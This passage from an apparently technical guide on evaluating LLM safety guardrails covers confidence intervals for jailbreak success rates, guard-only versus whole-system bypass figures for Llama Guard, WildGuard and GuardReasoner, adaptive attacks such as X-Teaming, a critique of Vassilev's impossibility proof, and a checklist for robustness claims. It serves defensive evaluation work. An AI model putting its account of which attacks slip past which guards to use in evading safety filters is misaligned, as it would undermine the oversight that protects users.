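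In Kanwat's comparison of hard labels with segment-max training, the two guards had very different false-positive rates. Without their scores for individual texts, nobody can compare them at the same false-positive rate or the same recall. Publishing those scores would take a researcher almost no effort and would let readers choose their own threshold.

A guard that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the tester has to report both error rates and leave the trade-off to the reader.

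### How precise is a result from 50 texts?

Adaptive attacks need many queries for each text, so researchers often run them on small samples. A confidence interval shows how much the result could be due to the choice of texts. Kanwat uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n texts, the ends of the interval are

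**( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )**

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 4 successes in 50, p is 0.08 and the calculation has three parts:

- p + z²/2n = 0.08 + 0.0384 = 0.1184
- z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) = 1.96 × √( 0.00147 + 0.00038 ) = 0.0844
- 1 + z²/n = 1.077

The interval therefore runs from (0.1184 − 0.0844) / 1.077 = 0.032 to (0.1184 + 0.0844) / 1.077 = 0.188. The attack succeeded on 8% of the texts in the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

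For 4 successful attacks on 50 texts, the more familiar formula, p ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n ), gives a range of 0.5% to 15.5%. Both ends are too low, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because the range then has zero width. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 50 texts is 0% to 7%, so a defence that stops all 50 attacks could still have a bypass rate of several percent. A tester would need roughly 700 texts to estimate a rate near 8% to within about 2 percentage points.

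A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling texts, not from the choice of attack, which is usually the larger problem. Against the same trained guard, one search got 4 of 50 texts past it (interval 3% to 19%) and another got 47 of 50 past it (84% to 98%). No statistical correction to the first result could have predicted the second. The bounds that certified guards provide are similarly limited, since they hold only for prompts like those used in calibration.

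### The guard alone or the whole system

A test can measure how often an attack gets past the guard, or how often a user ends up with a harmful answer. In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues measured both for nine jailbreak attacks on Llama 3 8B. The table shows averages over the nine attacks:

| Guard | What it checks | Attempts that passed the guard | Attempts that produced a harmful answer |
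|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | Responses | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Responses | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Llama Guard let 70.4% of the attack prompts through, but only 22.7% led to a harmful answer, mostly because the model itself refused. Without the guard, 23.7% did, so the guard lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. A developer who reported only the success rate of the whole system would credit the guard with the model's refusals.

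The results for responses understate how often the guards miss harmful answers. For guards that check responses, the two columns are identical because both count the harmful answers that got through as a share of all attempts, and most attempts produced no harmful answer. Llama Guard's 22.5% on responses is therefore not directly comparable with its 70.4% on prompts. If the model produced harmful answers at the same 23.7% rate as before, Llama Guard let about 95% of them through, WildGuard about two thirds and GuardReasoner about 60%. These estimates are rough because some of the attacks adjusted to the system they were attacking, so the model may have produced more harmful answers in some tests than in others.

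The averages also hide large differences between attacks. A multi-turn attack called X-Teaming succeeded 91% of the time without a guard, and at least 85% with all but one of the defences in the survey. Most of the other attacks succeeded less than a quarter of the time even without a guard. For a developer who expects determined attackers, X-Teaming's success rate matters more than the average.

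The guard's own bypass rate is better for finding and fixing a weakness in the guard. An attack's success rate against the whole system is closer to the risk that users face, but it changes whenever the developer changes the language model. Kanwat's figures cover only the guard, so they are upper bounds on the harm from an attack that also has to get a model to comply. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on detectors had to both evade the detector and make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

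Whole-system figures also depend on how the researchers judge the answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the answers for harm and counted only those rated 5, the highest score, so their figures leave out less serious failures. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, in case the automated scoring had wrongly counted some as successful.

### Security, efficiency and utility

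Wang and colleagues propose judging guards on security, efficiency and utility. They measure security by the two success rates in the table, efficiency by the delay and graphics memory use that the guard adds, and utility by the false-positive rate on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Measuring all three can change which guard looks best. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, had the best security on both prompts and responses. When it checked prompts, it also used the most memory and was one of the two slowest guards. Most of the others added no more than half a second of delay. An application that moderates a chat in real time might reasonably choose a weaker but faster guard, but one that reviews documents overnight has no reason to.

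The framework has no separate measure for attacks on the guard itself. Most of the nine attacks aim to make the language model answer, and get past the guard only incidentally. A universal trigger could therefore get past a guard that scores well on security in this framework. Developers who use the framework should add an adaptive attack on the guard and report the result separately.

Attackers can also reduce utility by adding text that makes a guard block harmless content. This deprives users of legitimate answers and can make a service unusable.

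### Vassilev's impossibility proof

Some claims about guards come from mathematics instead of experiments. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it as proof that some prompt can always defeat an AI system's guardrails.

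The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Its main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that everything an AI system does is computation. It models guardrails as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The theorem says that for any checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify. The proof has four steps:

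1. Choose a large number n, and consider statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify one of these statements. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
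3. This program needs a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. The program would then output a prompt that no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements.

The argument is standard, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about guardrails. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guard can block the prompt without determining this length, and the prompts in the proof all come from the set that the policy blocks. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but gives no argument for this step.

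The theorem doesn't imply that every guard can be evaded. A guard that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it, since its checker still can't verify some true statements, but no prompt gets past it. This guard would be useless in practice, so the example doesn't show that good guards can be perfect.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, but its conclusion is even harder to defend. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a perfect guard always exists when texts have a maximum length, because the forbidden texts then form a finite list. Nobody could write that list down, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of just 100 tokens. But that obstacle is practical, so it can't support a proof that ignores practical limits.

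Amer and colleagues give a more careful impossibility result. They consider a model that can output any text of any length, and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. An algorithm can easily do this for a list of banned phrases, but by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide every case for a policy on what a program does when run. Any guard for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

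### Why existence doesn't determine cost

Even infinitely many mistakes may not matter in practice. If a guard makes them only on texts longer than a trillion tokens, no user will ever see one. More generally, Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as the developer wants, although their proof doesn't give a practical way to build it.

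An attacker doesn't follow a fixed pattern of use, so a low average error isn't enough. Amer and colleagues express the risk as

**expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ**

where α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that this would cause. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $2 per use. No impossibility theorem provides any of these three numbers. They have to come from measurements and estimates.

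The proofs also don't establish how much it costs to find an attack. Liu and colleagues paid about $0.10 for 2,000 queries to Jev. At that price, an attacker would spend about $50 on average to find a successful attack if one random attempt in a million worked, and $50 million if one in a trillion did. A successful attack exists in both cases, but the guard is easy to break only in the first.

Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack. In its announcement, NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, and the experiments on adaptive attacks support it better than the proof does. Amer and colleagues similarly recommend setting a tolerated error rate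 for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker, rather than promising that a system will never produce a certain output.

### A checklist for robustness claims

- Did anyone attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works? A success rate of zero on a published list of attacks is weak evidence.
- Could the attacker see verdicts, scores or weights, and how many queries did they have for each text? Check whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.
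- What did the developer leave out of training? New wording is a much easier test than new structures, positions and languages.
- Is the figure an average over attacks, the result of the best single attack, or the worst case for each text?
- What is the miss rate without an attack? Use it with the bypass rate to calculate the total miss rate under attack.
- How many harmless texts does the guard flag, and do the guards in the comparison have the same false-positive rate? The harmless texts should include some that look like attacks.
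- How many texts did the test use, and how wide is the interval? Many attempts on a few texts are not a substitute for more texts.
- Did the tester try ordinary harmless text with the same query budget? If it works nearly as well as the attack, the supposed cause of the weakness is probably incomplete.
- Does the figure describe the guard alone or the whole system? For a whole system, look for the success rate without the guard and for a human check of the answers counted as harmful.
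- Has the developer released the scores for individual texts, so that other people can recalculate the results at another threshold?
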